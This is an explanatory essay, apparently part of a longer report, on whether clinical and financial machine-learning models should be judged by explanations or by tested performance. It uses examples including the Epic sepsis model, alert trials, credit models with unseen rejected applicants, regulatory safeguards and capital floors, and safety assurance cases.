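Some researchers would put less effort into testing explanations and more into testing whether the model works, as regulators do with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood.

### Why might testing protect patients better than explanations?

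The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on the question and finds no consensus, but identifies London as the leading opponent of requiring explanations. London argues that medicine knows too little about the causes of disease for explanations to be a safe guide, and that trial results are often more reliable than the theories behind them. For example, many people expected high doses of vitamins to protect health, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often. London also warns that choosing a less accurate model can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

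Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not a single prediction, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case makes sense. The three would rely on thorough validation instead. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi did recommend using explanations to audit models for bias, and said doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

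Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images, where a highlighted patch could mean many things. In a health record, a high glucose reading has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. But the inputs in the insulin experiment also had clear meanings, and doctors still couldn't reliably recognise false explanations.

Blackman and Veerapen add a logical argument for black boxes. Explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best model overall must be at least as accurate as the best explainable one. This is true, but noisy data can make it hard to tell which model is best.

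The comparison with medicines also has limits. Cinà and colleagues point out that only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, partly because someone has to recognise when the machines go wrong. A drug is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study each adjusted Epic's second sepsis model to their own past patients, so the test in each hospital was of a slightly different model.

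### What can good average results hide?

Evidence that a model works can hide harm to a small group. London responds to the asthma example by arguing that the pneumonia model correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. On this view, the hospital should test the decision itself.

Suppose it does, by randomly assigning 4,000 pneumonia patients to admission by doctors or by the model:

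| | Deaths when doctors decide | Deaths when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma (100 in each group) | 5 | 10 |
| All other patients (1,900 in each group) | 195 | 150 |
| Everyone (2,000 in each group) | 200 | 160 |

The model saves 40 lives overall, a statistically significant improvement, so the trial is a success. Deaths among people with asthma have doubled from five to ten, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A readable model would have shown the asthma pattern before any patient was at risk. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. This wouldn't catch harmful patterns that look plausible, so a trial would still be necessary.

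A model can also get good results for an illegal reason. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Suppose a model infers from joint bank accounts who is married, and single people in its data default slightly more often. The pattern improves the model's score when its predictions are tested against outcomes. An auditor who compared rejection rates would see that the lender rejects single people more often, but not whether this was because of their marital status or their incomes. An attribution could help by pointing to joint accounts, though someone would still have to recognise that they indicate marital status.

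Even if a model is right about 90% of people like her, a rejected loan applicant still doesn't know whether her own file contains a mistake. *“Just” accuracy?* makes a related argument in medicine, that allocating scarce care fairly requires explanations as well as accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients can still question and appeal against a decision if a person makes it using a black box as one source of information. That works if the person has other grounds for the decision, but a loan officer who simply follows the score can tell the applicant little except that it was too low.

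Explanations may also affect who is responsible for a mistake. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares an "Oracle" that gives no reasons with an "AI Colleague" that does, and argues that the difference matters when the law divides liability between doctors, hospitals and manufacturers.

### What did testing reveal about the Epic sepsis model?

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model when Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and that the model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms.

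The researchers discovered this without an explanation of the model, but they needed a good definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had tested its model against billing codes, a definition that one of the researchers called imprecise. Proof that a model works is therefore only as reliable as the definition of the outcome it predicts.

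Later studies showed that results from one hospital may not apply to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

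In 2026, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients. The second was better in all four health systems, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. An explanation of one patient's score wouldn't have shown that the threshold was wrong for the hospital.

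Their test also left some questions open. They excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help create the evidence that it was correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change when the new model arrived.

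Evidence that a model performs poorly isn't enough to end its use, either. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

An accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether Epic's model saved lives, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured real-world effects on care or patients.

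The randomised trials suggest that alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert in the health record and a message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the typical wait fell by only four minutes.

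The evidence on deaths is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes one randomised trial in which mortality was lower and another in which a model had no material effect on the sepsis outcomes measured. In a large non-randomised study, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours, but those patients may have differed in other ways, such as having sepsis that was easier to recognise.

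*Digital innovation in healthcare* shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. It used the records of 718,000 patients in four groups of English hospitals. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after sepsis screening began, but mortality had already been changing. After allowing for this, the study found a significant reduction in two of the three groups that had introduced screening.

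These results partly support London's argument. A trial can show that an alert helps patients even if nobody can explain why it went off. But the trials tested different models together with different responses from staff, so a hospital can't treat them as proof that its own alert works.

### Why is such proof harder to get in finance?

Financial outcomes arrive late. A lender that introduces a model in January has to wait 18 months to learn how many borrowers from the first six months default within a year. It may have to wait much longer to see how the model does in a recession. An investor can need about 15 years to tell whether a strategy works. SR 26-2's outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with results, has the same limits.

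Lenders also never see whether the people they reject would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The model approves 700 with an average predicted risk of 4%, and rejects 300 with an average of 20%. A year later, 28 of the approved borrowers have defaulted, exactly as predicted. But the lender would see the same 28 defaults if the true risk of the rejected group were 6%. In that case it turned away 282 people who would have repaid, rather than the 240 the model predicted, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its records. Hospitals have less of this problem because they can usually see what happens to patients whose alarm didn't go off.

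The lender could find out by approving a random 100 of the 300. If the model is right, about 20 will default. At a loss of £5,000 each, the test would cost £100,000, and it would leave some people with debts they can't repay. The margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, small enough to tell a risk of 20% from one of 6%. A cheaper method is to check how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but those another lender accepted are probably safer than the rest. Both methods test whether the lender was right about the group, but they don't explain why any one applicant was rejected.

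### When would the Financial Stability Institute accept a less explainable model?

In their 2025 paper for the institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise for supervisors. Banks and insurers would first set explainability standards for each use, stricter for riskier uses, and might need several explanation methods to meet them. A firm that wanted to use a complex model might have to justify it by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios.

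Supervisors could then allow some models that fall short of the standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the model's performance "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use is. The paper suggests these safeguards:

| Safeguard | A problem it could catch | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent tests of stability and repeatability, including by outsiders | Predictions that change for no good reason | Why a stable prediction is high |
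| Continuous monitoring of outputs | A sudden rise in rejections | Whether the applicants or the model caused it |
| Stronger risk management and data controls | An input recorded after the default | How the model uses correct data |
| Human oversight | A decision that contradicts facts the reviewer knows | The model's own reasons |
| Disclosure of how the firm adjusted the model to make it more reliable | Weak or missing adjustments | Any individual decision |
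| Circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions | Use in a crisis unlike the training data | Mistakes in normal conditions |
| Readiness to withdraw a high-impact model quickly | Continued use after someone finds a flaw | Flaws that nobody has noticed |

The performance condition is reasonable, but lenders will find it hard to meet honestly, because a new model can look better on approved borrowers and still be wrong about the people it rejects. Human oversight may also be weaker than it seems, since a reviewer with no information beyond the model's output can only accept that output or guess. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider overall accountability more important than human oversight.

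None of these safeguards would produce the reasons that a US loan rejection letter must contain. The compromise is therefore better suited to a model that helps a bank detect fraud than to one that decides who gets a loan.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are stricter about models that calculate a bank's required capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs its losses. They suggest that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk and lending, or set a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the fully phased-in floor is 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated with a standard formula. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are £1 billion under the formula and £600 million under its own model. The bank must use £725 million, so at a minimum capital ratio of 8% it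 needs £58 million of capital instead of £48 million. With a floor of 85%, it would need £68 million.

The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands it. But it also reduces the reward for a good one, and it doesn't show why the model classified the loans as safe.

### What is a safety assurance case?

Hospitals could also combine tests and explanations in a safety assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written such cases for railways and nuclear plants. The writer divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Here is a simplified, invented case for the claim that a hospital can safely use a sepsis alert alongside its normal checks:

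| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model catches enough cases early | A test on the hospital's own patients | Patients without a blood count may have no reliable score |
| It doesn't just react to treatment that has already begun | SHAP scores, and a test of the model without antibiotic orders | Other inputs may reveal the same treatment |
| Nurses can cope with the false alarms | A trial period on two wards | Other wards may be busier |
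| Staff would notice if the model got worse | Monthly checks against confirmed cases | Alerts may affect which cases doctors confirm |

The explanation supports only the second claim, and the hospital can check it with another test. If the SHAP scores turned out unreliable, the hospital would know which part of its argument had failed.

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli examined this use of explanations in a 2022 paper on machine learning in healthcare. Their example was a system that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. They used explanation methods to produce evidence for a safety argument and concluded that the methods are valuable but can't establish safety on their own. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for including explanations in the health service's safety work.

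An assurance case is more useful than a SHAP chart alone because it states what the chart is meant to prove. Its quality still depends on which claims its writers think of. A team that had never considered how treatment affects the data could write a convincing case for the pneumonia model without mentioning asthma. The case also covers the whole system, so a patient who read it would learn why the hospital trusts the alert but not why it went off for them.
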